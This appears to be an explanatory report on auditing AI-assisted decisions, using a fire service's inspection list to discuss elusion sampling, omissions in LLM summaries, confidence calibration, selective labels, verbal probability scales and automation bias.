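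Rare items are especially hard to measure by sampling. Lawyers have often sampled about 2,400 documents because, as *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) explains, that gives a margin of error of two percentage points with 95% confidence. But two percent of a huge collection is still a lot of documents. The law firm Sidley describes a patent dispute, *Deal Genius v. O2COOL*, in which the plaintiff had to test the documents it had discarded. According to the decision on FindLaw, it sampled 2,397 of them and found two that were relevant. It had apparently discarded 590,706 documents, so the best estimate is that it missed about 490 relevant ones, with a 95% interval from 60 to almost 1,800.

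e-Discovery Team's *An Elusive Dialogue on Legal Search* (2012) discusses another project, in which a sample taken before the search contained 2 relevant documents in 1,507 and a sample of the discards afterwards contained 1 in 1,065. Roitblat pointed out that the difference was not statistically significant, so the samples couldn't show that the search had lowered the proportion of relevant documents among those left behind.

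Repeating the test until it passes makes the result less reliable. This added risk is substantial with samples of 20, although Roitblat calls it small in a footnote. If 5% of a group is hazardous, a sample of 20 has a 36% chance of containing no hazard. If the service changes its filter after each failure and the changes make no difference, the chance of at least one clean sample in three attempts is 74%.

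The test can also miss errors by the people who review the system's output. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, published by an association of e-discovery specialists, gives an invented example with five million documents. Reviewers accept 250,000 as relevant and reject 750,000, while the software sets aside the other four million unread. A sample suggests that 80,000 of the unread documents are relevant, so recall appears to be 250,000/330,000, or 76%. But samples from the other two piles show that only 225,000 of the accepted documents are relevant and that reviewers wrongly rejected 300,000, so recall is 225,000/605,000, or 37%.

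ACEDS also reports a real case from a June 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave. Estimated recall was 100% based on a sample of the software's discards, but 64% based on an expert's blind review of a sample from the whole collection. The article's author advises plaintiffs, who benefit from stricter tests of what defendants hand over, but Grossman and Cormack make the same argument, and a judge in *In re Insulin Pricing Litigation* ordered sampling from all the piles in 2025. For the fire service, the equivalent is to include in the sample recommended buildings that the duty officer turned down.

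Inspectors shouldn't know which group a building came from, because they may look less carefully if they know the system rejected it. The service can hide this by mixing the sampled buildings with some from the daily list. It also needs a clear definition of a hazard, because inspectors may disagree about what counts as one. According to e-Discovery Team, human reviewers in one large study agreed only 28% of the time on average.

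### Options that nobody generated

An elusion test needs a list of discarded options, and some questions don't produce one. Suppose the head of fire prevention asks a language model how to reduce the risk from a derelict mill. The model suggests eight measures, such as fencing the site or clearing out rubbish. The log can't show which other measures were possible.

The service can estimate the number by asking a team of officers to write their own list without seeing the model's. The team comes up with six measures, four of which are also on the model's list. Together the two lists contain 8 + 6 − 4 = 10 different measures.

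Ecologists have the same problem when they estimate the size of an animal population. They catch some animals, mark and release them, and later count how many of a second catch have marks. The method is called capture-recapture, and its simplest formula is

N = n₁n₂/m = (8 × 6)/4 = 12

Here n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the two lists and m is the number of shared items. The model listed four of the team's six measures, or two-thirds. If the model's full list of eight also covers two-thirds of all possible measures, there are 12 in total. The two lists together contain 10 different measures, so about two are on neither list.

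This assumes that being on one list doesn't make a measure more likely to be on the other, which is rarely true of ideas. Obvious measures tend to appear on both lists and obscure ones on neither, so the overlap is too large and the estimate too low. Suppose six more measures depend on a new law that the officers haven't heard of and the model wasn't trained on, so both lists omit them. The calculation still gives 12, but the true number is 18. If the model learned from the same manuals as the officers, they will miss many of the same measures.

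The estimate gets worse if the officers see the model's list first. If they copied from it until all six of their measures were also on the model's list, the formula would give (8 × 6)/6 = 8, which would suggest that the model's list was complete.

With lists this short, a single match also changes the estimate considerably. Three shared measures would give 16, and five would give 9.6. The result could therefore depend on whether someone counts "secure the windows" and "board up the ground floor" as the same measure. The service should treat the estimate as a rough minimum. It will learn more if the second list comes from people with different knowledge, such as insurers or electricians. A second language model is a weaker choice because it was probably trained on much of the same text.

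### What language models drop from summaries

Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) point out in *COVERAGE-TRACE* that an omission from a summary, unlike a false statement, leaves no words to compare with the source. Most of the detailed evidence on omissions comes from hospitals, where language models now draft summaries of patients' records.

*OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites two earlier evaluations. Kahl and colleagues (2026) had clinicians check 147 AI-generated chart summaries, and the clinicians found 46 omissions but only five invented statements. Williams and colleagues (2025) examined GPT-4's summaries of emergency visits and found omissions in 47% and invented statements in 42%.

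Lin and colleagues then built a tool to look for omissions. They trained a model on records of 5,000 hospital admissions to predict which sentences in a patient's notes clinicians would cover in their own summaries. For a new summary, the tool selects the 100 sentences that the model scores highest. A language model checks whether the summary covers each one, and the tool lists any that are missing as possible omissions. This takes less than 20 seconds and costs 3 to 13 cents per summary.

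To test the tool, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro summarise 25 admissions. Two clinicians independently reviewed the ten highest-ranked possible omissions for each summary.

| Judged a clinically meaningful omission | Trained model chose the sentences | GPT-5-mini chose the sentences |
|---|---|---|
| By at least one clinician | 141 of 250 (5.6 per summary) | 83 of 250 (3.3 per summary) |
| By both clinicians | 71 of 250 (2.8 per summary) | 17 of 250 (0.7 per summary) |
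| Summaries with at least one that both confirmed | 24 of 25 | 12 of 25 |

Almost every summary therefore lacked something that both clinicians considered important. The exact figures are less certain. The clinicians saw only ten candidates per summary from each version of the tool, so there may have been more omissions. But the researchers didn't mix in sentences that the summary had covered, so nobody knows how readily the clinicians would have confirmed a false alarm. Each candidate also came with a short explanation written by a language model, which may have influenced the clinicians. All the records came from internal medicine at one hospital centre.

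The average of 5.6 omissions is much higher than the rate in Kahl and colleagues' evaluation, which works out at about one omission for every three summaries. The systems and summaries differed, but the method may also explain part of the gap. Clinicians who receive a list of possible omissions are likely to notice things they would have missed without it. If so, asking people whether a summary seems complete will undercount omissions.

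The tool learned to score importance from summaries that clinicians wrote, so it will give a low score to anything they habitually leave out.

Karkehabadi and colleagues tried a method that doesn't need examples of human summaries. It changes one fact in the source, keeps the summary the same, and measures how much the change affects the probability that a language model assigns to the summary. A large effect suggests that the summary contains the fact. They tested the method on 80 matched pairs of summaries, in which one covered a fact and the other omitted it. After they adjusted for the effect of harmless rewording, the method scored between 0.59 and 0.62 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, which is too weak for an audit.

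The fire service has an easier task because each of its summaries is one sentence based on known register fields. It can draw up a short list of facts that the sentence must mention whenever they apply, such as a blocked exit or people sleeping on the premises. A program can compare the fields with the sentence and flag any required fact that is missing. The program doesn't have to judge which facts are important, because the service has already decided.

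### Recording rejected plans

An AI agent, a system that carries out a task in multiple steps, may consider and abandon several plans. International guidance from July 2026 advises developers of such agents to log how the agent divided up its goal, which plans it rejected, and how the information it retrieved affected its decisions. An auditor could then ask whether a better plan was available, which they couldn't determine from a log of completed actions alone.

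The objection is that a language model's account of its rejected plans is generated text, like the reasons it gives. The account may leave out plans that affected the choice, or include weak alternatives that played no part in it.

This objection applies most strongly when someone asks the model afterwards what else it considered. A model can answer that question fluently even if it produced only one plan. The evidence is better if the system generates and stores the plans before choosing one. In the fire example, the service could have the model write a numbered list of measures for the mill, save the list, and make a separate request to choose from it. A program would check that the chosen measure was on the list. The auditor would then know that the other measures were listed before the choice, although the reasons given for rejecting them could still be inaccurate.

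The auditor can check those reasons with a version of the removal test. Suppose the model rejected fencing the site as too expensive. The auditor halves the cost in the stored input and reruns the choice several times. If the model still rejects fencing every time, cost may not have been the deciding factor. The auditor can also remove the chosen measure from the list. If the model then picks a measure other than the one it had described as second-best, its account of the alternatives was unreliable.

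Each rejected option in the record should have a label showing whether the system stored it before the choice or the model named it afterwards. An auditor can count the stored options as omissions, but should use the options named afterwards only as leads.

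## Recording how uncertain the system was and what it told the person

Suppose the fire service wants to show the duty officer how likely each building is to be hazardous. Risk model 3.2 gave Building 132 a score of 0.81, but that score is a weighted sum, not a probability. To get a percentage, the system looks up the score in a conversion table that an analyst built from past inspections. The table converts every score of 0.60 or more to 80%, so all five buildings on the list that morning have the same label, "80% likely to be hazardous".

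### Four entries behind one percentage

An auditor who finds only "80%" in the record can do very little with it. The record needs four entries:

| What to record | Entry for Building 132 |
|---|---|
| The quantity that the system computed | Score of 0.81, converted to a probability of 0.80 |
| How the system computed it | Weighted sum from risk model 3.2, then conversion table 1 |
| What the officer saw | "80% likely to be hazardous", in red |
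| The event | Inspectors who visit today find at least one hazard on the written list |

The event that a probability refers to is the easiest entry to forget, because the people who built the system know what they meant. But a reader could also take "hazardous" to mean that a fire will break out within a year, and would then expect four of the five buildings to burn. Nobody can check the probability against outcomes without knowing which event it refers to.

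HL7's standard for risk assessments in health records already has separate fields for the outcome, its probability (as a number or a range), a label such as "high", the reasoning behind the prediction, the period that the probability covers and the method of assessment. But the outcome, probability and period are optional, so a hospital can file a valid record that describes the risk only as "high".

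### Calibration and the Brier score

Probabilities are calibrated if events given an 80% chance happen 80% of the time. Suppose the service shows 50 buildings over ten mornings, all labelled 80%. Inspectors visit every one and find hazards in 30, or 60%. If the true rate were 80%, a result this low would occur only about once in 1,000 times, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The 95% interval for the true rate is 46% to 72%.

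The Brier score measures the error in each probability and averages the squares:

B = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the stated probability for building i, and yᵢ is 1 if inspectors found a hazard and 0 if they didn't. A perfect score is 0. For the 50 buildings,

B = [30 × (0.8 − 1)² + 20 × (0.8 − 0)²]/50 = (1.2 + 12.8)/50 = 0.28

Stating 60% for every building would have given a score of (4.8 + 7.2)/50 = 0.24. Even stating 50% would have given 0.25, a better score than that of the label the service used.

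Correcting the label to 60% would make the system calibrated but not much more useful. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) gives the example of a system that reports 0.6 confidence in every answer and is right 60% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone separate the right answers from the wrong ones. That ability is called discrimination, and an officer with time for three visits needs a system that has it.

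Suppose a better model had given 30 of the buildings a probability of 80% and the other 20 a probability of 30%, and that 24 of the first group and 6 of the second were hazardous. This model is also calibrated, and its Brier score is 0.18. Researchers usually measure discrimination with the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen hazardous building has a higher probability than a randomly chosen safe one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUROC is 0.5 for the single label of 60% and 0.75 for the better model.

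Another common measure, expected calibration error, is the average gap between stated and actual rates across bands of predictions. Its value depends on the choice of bands, so the service should keep every individual probability and outcome, not just the summary.

### What each measure costs

A scoring model trained to predict hazards can return a probability with no extra work. The nearest equivalent for a language model is the probability it assigned to the text of its answer, for example to "A" rather than "B" in a multiple-choice question. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) notes that suppliers of commercial models often withhold these probabilities, and cites evidence that training a model on human feedback distorts them.

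Asking the model to state its confidence takes one request and works with any language model. But ffrench-Constant and colleagues acknowledge that the number may partly reflect how the prompt framed the question. The record therefore needs the exact wording of the request for confidence as well as the reply.

Another approach is to run the same request several times and count how often the answers agree. Ten runs cost about ten times as much as one. Agreement shows that the model would probably give the same answer again, but it can give the same wrong answer every time. Agreement is also a weak signal when there are few runs. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that with two runs, agreement had an AUROC of 0.63 in the humanities and 0.71 in mathematics, lower than stated confidence with the same number of runs.

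A prediction set gives several possible answers, with a guarantee about how often the right one is among them. Suppose inspectors have graded 99 buildings as safe, minor or serious, after a model gave each grade a probability. For each building, an analyst subtracts the probability of the inspectors' grade from 1, so a large result means the model gave that grade a low probability. For a 90% guarantee, the analyst takes the 90th smallest result, because 90% of (99 + 1) is 90. If that value is 0.85, the set for a new building includes every grade with a probability of at least 0.15. A building with probabilities of 0.10 for safe, 0.30 for minor and 0.60 for serious gets the set "minor or serious".

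The set will include the right grade at least 90% of the time, on average, if the new building comes from the same population as the 99. The method needs those 99 known outcomes, and sometimes the set contains all three grades, which is no help. Coverage could also differ by building type, such as 95% for houses and 60% for warehouses, and the average would not show this. The record should hold the set, the guaranteed coverage and a reference to the 99 buildings.

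### How current models perform

Language models differ widely in how well their stated confidence matches their accuracy. ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, each with four options, and asked for an answer and a probability. Guessing at random and stating 25% each time gives an expected Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, close to the 0.105 of a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question. Five models did worse than random guessing. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, although it was among Google's newest models in the test.

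The accuracy of a model's stated confidence also depends on how difficult the task is. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025, which stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. In one test, the models guessed the age at which a person would die and gave the probability that the guess was within a certain number of years. The researchers could calculate the true probability from official life tables. On the hardest version, the models stated 34.2% when the true figure was 9.6%, but on easier versions they tended to be underconfident. A service that tests its system on easy cases could therefore raise its percentages for hard cases when it should lower them.

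In a study of research mathematics, the task was closer to making a recommendation because the model proposed the options itself. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures that it rated itself at least 50% likely to settle. After the researchers removed problems that were already solved or badly stated, 87 remained. The model's average stated probability was 61.7%, but it settled nine of the 87 (10.3%). Its Brier score of 0.351 was worse than the 0.25 it would have got by stating 50% for every problem.

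The model's probabilities still helped rank the problems, with an AUROC of 0.714. It settled 4 of the 17 problems it had rated at 75% or higher, compared with 5 of the other 70. These numbers are small, and some of the problems shared a method of proof. The way the model picked the problems may also explain part of its overconfidence, since a list of the items a model rates highest, such as the fire service's top five, tends to include those it overestimated.

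Yona and colleagues found that published AUROC values for factual questions mostly fall between 0.70 and 0.85. An AUROC in this range limits how well a service can use a confidence threshold to separate wrong answers from correct ones. They simulated a system with an AUROC of 0.71 that was wrong 25% of the time. To bring its errors down to 5%, it would have had to withhold 52% of its correct answers.

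### Outcomes known only for inspected buildings

The service knows the outcomes for the 50 buildings it inspected, but not for the buildings it left off the list. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) credits Lakkaraju and colleagues with formalising this problem for machine learning in 2017, under the name "selective labels". Medical researchers had long known it as verification bias. If a hospital gives the definitive test only to patients who already look ill, it can't tell how often its first test misses the disease in everyone else.

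*Calibrated Selective Classification* (2022) includes a simple case in which a model's probabilities are exactly right for one group and too low by a fixed amount for another. If the system gives predictions only for the first group, its measured calibration error is zero. That is desirable when the system is meant to withhold predictions about cases it can't judge, but it would mislead a fire service. If the probabilities were right for the five buildings on the list and 10 percentage points too low for the other 295, the average error across all 300 would be 9.8 points, but inspecting the five listed buildings would not reveal it.

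Selective checking can also make a well-calibrated system look miscalibrated. Suppose the service gives each of 100 buildings a 60% chance of being hazardous, and 60 of them are. The officer sends inspectors to 50 buildings that worry local crews, and the inspectors find hazards in 40. The system appears underconfident because 80% of the inspected buildings are hazardous, and nobody sees that only 20 of the other 50 are. *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022) reports the same effect in simulations. A perfectly calibrated model seemed to predict too little risk when positive cases were more likely to have a known outcome, and too much when negative cases were.

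In those simulations, weighting the known cases, as in inverse-propensity estimation, recovered the true calibration. This is much harder when the person choosing had information that isn't in the data, such as the crews' worries. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) discusses this problem using the example of a judge. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) points out that, without further assumptions, nobody can work out a model's average error from selected outcomes, however many there are.

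Random visits to excluded buildings provide the missing outcomes, but a sample of 20 is too small to test calibration. The interval for the buildings below the cut-off was wide enough to include average stated probabilities of both 2% and 20%. No calibration result would cover Building 217, because the system never gave it a probability.

The service should therefore state next to any calibration figure which buildings it covers, for example, "The stated probability was 80% and the observed rate was 60% in 50 inspected buildings from the daily list. Buildings off the list were not tested."

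### Likelihood in words

Many organisations prefer words to percentages, partly to avoid suggesting more precision than they have. American intelligence agencies give their words fixed meanings in Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015). Analysts have to use one of two sets of terms:

| First set | Second set | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
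| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

Neighbouring bands share an endpoint, so 80% could be "likely" or "very likely". A program that picks the word needs a rule for such cases. The word also can't replace the number in the record. The fire service stated 80% and found 60%, and both count as "likely", so storing only the word would have hidden the error.

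ICD 203 separates the likelihood of an event from the analyst's confidence in the basis for that judgement. Confidence depends on things like the quality and quantity of the sources. A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and confidence in that estimate is high. An officer might also put the chance of a hazard at 50% because nobody knows anything about the building, but confidence in that estimate would be low. To prevent confusion, the directive forbids analysts to combine a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence. The record for Building 132 could read: "A hazard is likely (55–80%). Confidence in this estimate is moderate, because the building's age is certain but the violation count rests on one report, 11 weeks old."

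The National Intelligence University (NIU) notes that the October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes was among the estimates that used confidence language without explaining it. Congress responded in 2004 by requiring reviews of whether analysts properly express uncertainty, and the first edition of ICD 203 followed in 2007.

Readers often don't give probability words their official meanings. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) showed 924 members of the public statements from American intelligence reports and asked what range of probabilities the writers had in mind. With the words alone, people's ranges overlapped the official ones by 32% on average. Putting the official numbers in brackets after the word raised this to 66%. A link to the full table, or a box that appeared when the reader moved the cursor over the word, helped far less.

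Mandel and Irwin (2021) objected in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes* that this measure penalised precise readers. Someone who took "likely" to mean 60–75% scored only 60%, although that range lies entirely within the official one. With a measure that gives such readers full marks, agreement was 51% for words alone, 60% with the table and 82% with brackets. The order of the formats hardly changed, so the case for brackets doesn't depend on the choice of measure. A duty officer who sees the same scale every morning might do better than these participants, but brackets are easy to add.

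The record should also name the scale that defines words such as "likely". *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* gives the range for "likely" as 66–90% at the European Food Safety Authority, 66–100% in reports by the UN's climate panel and 60–90% at NATO.

*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) compared the numbers 19 language models gave for 11 expressions of likelihood with a synthesis of 20 studies of people. The models put the expressions in the same order as people did, but mostly gave them higher values. "Possible" averaged about 51% for the models and 37% for people. If a language model writes the sentences on the officer's screen, a program should insert the likelihood term from a fixed table so that the model doesn't choose it.

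### What users infer from a model's text

When the screen doesn't show a model's confidence as a number, people judge it from how the model writes. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how accurate these judgments are in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. They asked 301 participants to read explanations that GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o had written for its answers, and to estimate the chance that each answer was right. They then compared these estimates with the models' internal probabilities, which the participants didn't see.

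The models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78. Participants who read the models' ordinary explanations reached only about 0.59 to 0.60, slightly better than guessing. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at spotting the wrong ones. An officer might trust a building's place on the list more because the sentence beside it is longer.

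Wording did affect participants' estimates, which were lower when an explanation began with "I am not sure". When the researchers kept only the responses in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's estimates became better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones. However, the participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't become more accurate. Most participants lacked the expertise to find a better answer even when they had reason to doubt the model's. The models are also old now, and the researchers did the matching in their analysis rather than in a new experiment.

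Models don't reliably supply such wording unprompted. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites research in which models used few hedges because they were biased towards sounding helpful and decisive. It also cites a study in which models were less likely to explain probabilities when the scenario was severe or the user sounded anxious, and both conditions are common in a fire service. The service could test its screen by showing officers the sentences without the percentages, asking how likely each building is to be hazardous, and comparing their estimates with the recorded probabilities.

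### Faults in the confidence record

Even a record that states the event being predicted can mislead if the definition of that event changes. Suppose the service adds blocked stairwells to its written list of hazards. Inspectors will then find hazards in more buildings, and the system will seem better calibrated even though the model hasn't changed. The list therefore needs a version number, as the model does.

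Rounding and missing ranges make different predictions look alike. In the life-expectancy test by Michael and colleagues, the models without a reasoning mode gave rounded figures in 91% of their answers on average, so "80%" from one of them may be only a rough estimate. A scoring model might compute a range of 75–85% for one building and 40–95% for another, while the screen shows 80% for both. The record should keep the unrounded value and both ends of the range, and note that the officer saw only the rounded figure.

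Hedges tend to disappear when a language model rewrites a text. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) reports a real case where a small model turned a tentative reading of a scan into a definite diagnosis. Rewriting changed the degree of certainty in up to 75% of outputs, and most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to strengthen it as to weaken it. With medical text, the tendency to strengthen grew by 13 to 20 percentage points by the fifth rewrite. Instructions in the prompt reduced the problem but did not remove it. In the fire register, a crew's note that an exit "may be blocked" could reach the officer as "blocked exit". An auditor can catch this only if the record holds both the crew's note and the wording the officer saw.

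A change of threshold can look like a change in the model. Suppose the screen marks buildings in red when they score 0.75 or more, and someone lowers the threshold to 0.60. More buildings turn red, and a smaller share of them turn out to be hazardous. Unless the threshold has a version number and a date, an auditor will probably conclude that the model has got worse.

Finally, the record should distinguish a missing answer from a low score. ffrench-Constant and colleagues counted every refusal as a random answer with 25% confidence, because leaving refusals out would have made models that refuse hard questions look better. But for one type of question, most refusals were about copyright, so the 25% didn't measure uncertainty. If a program in the fire service filled Building 217's empty score with a zero, the building would look like one of the safest in the city. The entry should be "not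 scored", with the reason code. Averages should exclude such buildings and be shown with the number excluded.

### Why a confidence score is not a reason

Confidence scores don't show why the system recommended something, so some people object to keeping them as evidence. An auditor who wants reasons needs the components of the score and the removal test.

The percentage shows what warning the officer had and, when such percentages are compared with enough outcomes, how reliable those warnings are. An investigator will ask different questions if the officer skipped a building labelled 80% than if it was labelled 10%. Confidence can also guide the search for the reasons behind a recommendation, as it did in the Decision2Care study, where a sudden jump in confidence pointed the researchers to the report they should remove.

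The objection does apply to the screen. An officer who reads "80%: repeated violations" will assume that the violations produced the 80%, although Building 132 was on the list mainly because of its age. The service should show the percentage and the sentence as separate items.

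## Checking the record before the decision and recording what the person did

With half an hour before the crews leave, the duty officer doesn't have time to read a full recommendation record but can check five points in it. A program can prepare the answers on these points as it writes the record, and the officer or a second reviewer can go through them in a few minutes.

In the table, "slow" means someone checks the point before inspectors set out for the building. "Stop" means nobody uses the list until the head of fire prevention has cleared it.

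| Question | When to slow or stop | Answer for the morning in the example |
|---|---|---|
| How old is the fact that did most to put the building on the list? | Slow if it has no date or is past the maximum age for its field | Building 132 is listed mainly for its age, and a year of construction doesn't go out of date |
| How far is the last building on the list ahead of the next one? | Slow if one plausible error in the data would reverse the order | 0.002, so slow |
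| How many buildings did the system leave out, and why? | Stop if the groups don't add up to the register, or if one is far larger than usual | 40 for missing data, 60 by the 24-month rule and 295 below the cut-off. With the five shown, they add up to 400 |
| How often has this level of confidence turned out to be right? | Slow if chance can't explain the gap between stated and observed rates, or if there are too few results to tell | Stated 80%, observed 60% in 50 buildings, so slow |
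| What would change the recommendation? | Slow if someone can check it before the crews leave | An inspection date at rank 6 that is wrong by about five weeks, so slow |

The first four visits can go ahead. Before the fifth, the officer phones the prevention office to confirm when inspectors last visited the building at rank 6. If that visit was more than about five weeks before the date in the register, the building moves up to fifth. The officer should also read all five "80%" labels as 60%. The lower figure could matter to an officer deciding whether to take a crew off other work, though it doesn't change the order.

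Finding which fact did most to put a building on the list requires a removal test. With 12 values for each of five buildings, the test means rerunning a simple formula 60 times every morning.

People soon ignore a warning that appears every day. If 300 scores were spread evenly between 0 and 1, adjacent scores would be about 0.003 apart, so a margin of 0.002 is not unusual. The response to a narrow margin therefore has to be quick and easy. The screen could show ranks 5 and 6 as tied and let the officer choose between them, for instance by driving distance.

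None of the five questions would have singled out Building 217. Comparing the number of buildings with missing data against earlier days reveals a sudden fault but not a gap that has always been there. The service could add a limit on how long any building may go unscored, say 30 days. This would have caught Building 217 only if its field had been blank for longer than the limit.

### What to show and what to keep behind a click

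Record FS-1042 holds a reason for each of 400 buildings and three components for each of 300 scores. An auditor may need all of it, but an officer scrolling through it would probably miss the one line that mattered. The service can divide the material by who needs it and when.

| Where | What belongs there |
|---|---|
| On the screen at once | The five buildings, each with its sentence, its percentage and the observed rate for that percentage. Any check that calls for slowing or stopping. The number of buildings the system never scored |
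| One click away | The register fields behind each building, with sources and dates. The next ten buildings and their scores. The 40 buildings with missing data and the blank field in each |
| For the auditor only | All the scores and components, weights, prompts, version numbers and program logs |

Many users never open linked sources. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which 308 people answered factual questions with help from a chatbot. The chatbot gave links to sources in four of the eight questions, and 189 people never opened one. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) had 208 people judge an AI system's verdicts on news claims. The evidence opened in the same window, and 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim. The tasks differed too, so opening the evidence in the same window may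 not be the whole reason for the difference, but it is an easy improvement to make.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that people both act on an automated system's wrong advice and overlook problems the system fails to flag. An officer makes the first error by sending a crew to a demolished building because it is on the list, and the second by never asking about buildings that aren't on the list.

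Expertise reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

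Training and free choice don't remove automation bias either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on a trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six invented cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Physicians who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on average, while those whose recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%.

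People also make the opposite mistake of rejecting good advice. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) includes a study in which 27 people solved visual puzzles and then saw an AI system's answers. They had read that the system was right about 76% of the time. Seeing its answers raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%, so they would probably have done much better by copying every answer.

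### Do sources, alternatives and uncertainty help?

Experiments give mixed support for the idea that showing sources or confidence percentages on the screen improves decisions, and some results count against disclosure.

In the chatbot experiment with 308 people, half of the answers were wrong. Each participant saw answers with and without sources, and with and without an explanation.

| What came with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Confidence when it was wrong (1–7) |
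|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 4.92 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.43 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 5.47 |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 5.61 |

Sources moved people towards correct answers and away from wrong ones, while explanations made them agree more with both. But even with sources alone, the best format, participants got only about 53% of the questions right, barely better than chance, and they felt more confident than without sources. The test was hard because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong.

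Sources can raise trust even when nobody checks them. In *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025), 4,927 Americans rated how much they trusted AI-written search results. Reference links raised their trust just as much when the links were broken or invented as when they were valid. The study measured trust and willingness to share, not decisions, but it suggests that source links on an officer's screen will be reassuring whether or not they support anything.

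A list of alternative diagnoses, which should help people notice that the first suggestion is wrong, did not significantly improve radiologists' accuracy in one experiment. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports that 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases, either without AI or with GPT-4 output in one of three formats: a single diagnosis, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with short justifications, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Compared with no AI, the step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points. The single diagnosis raised it by 5.0 points and the list by 2.5, neither of which was statistically significant.

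When GPT-4's first diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw it in a list of five followed it in 63% to 80% of cases, compared with 25% to 31% for those who saw a single diagnosis. The researchers suggest that the list looks complete, so people stop thinking about what isn't on it.

That comparison is weaker than it looks because GPT-4 made different mistakes in each format. Its first diagnosis was right in 65% of cases in the list format and 80% with reasoning. When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases in which all the formats were equally right or equally wrong, radiologists scored 95.8% with the list and 94.0% with reasoning. Scores this high suggest that the AI was right in most of the remaining cases, so this check can't show how people treat wrong advice in a list. The researchers also note that the check removes the cases where AI support made the most difference.

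For the fire service, the next ten buildings should be one click away, partly because an officer who sees them beside the top five could easily take the 15 for everything worth considering. A line stating that the system left 100 buildings unscored helps counter that impression.

Evidence on showing uncertainty is just as divided. Cohen and colleagues gave 100 people ten visual puzzles each, with an AI system that was right on six of them. People working alone solved 24.6%. With the AI's answer they solved between 53.5% and 60.5%, and adding probabilities, a heat map or a written explanation made no significant difference. With 20 people per group, the study could have missed a moderate effect. In a similar test with verbal logic questions, explanations raised accuracy from 48.5% with the answer alone to 72.5%, while probabilities left it at 47.0%. Explanations may have helped there because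 people can follow a verbal argument and spot a bad step. Even with explanations, participants corrected fewer than half of the AI's errors.

In the puzzle study, 27 people saw an explanation after the AI's answer. Their confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale, and their accuracy stayed about the same (49.8% before, 48.8% after).

Warnings seem to work better when they differ from case to case. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial in which 72 physicians assessed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a rating and a traffic light based on the judgement of three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). The design doesn't show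 which of the two additions helped, and the traffic light gives a second opinion as well as indicating uncertainty.

Warnings that don't separate good advice from bad tend to change how much advice people accept overall. Li and Aral found that colouring text by the AI's confidence lowered trust whether the confidence was high or low. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) cites earlier work in which hedged answers made people accept less advice without making them more accurate. The identical "80%" beside all five buildings also doesn't separate good advice from bad.

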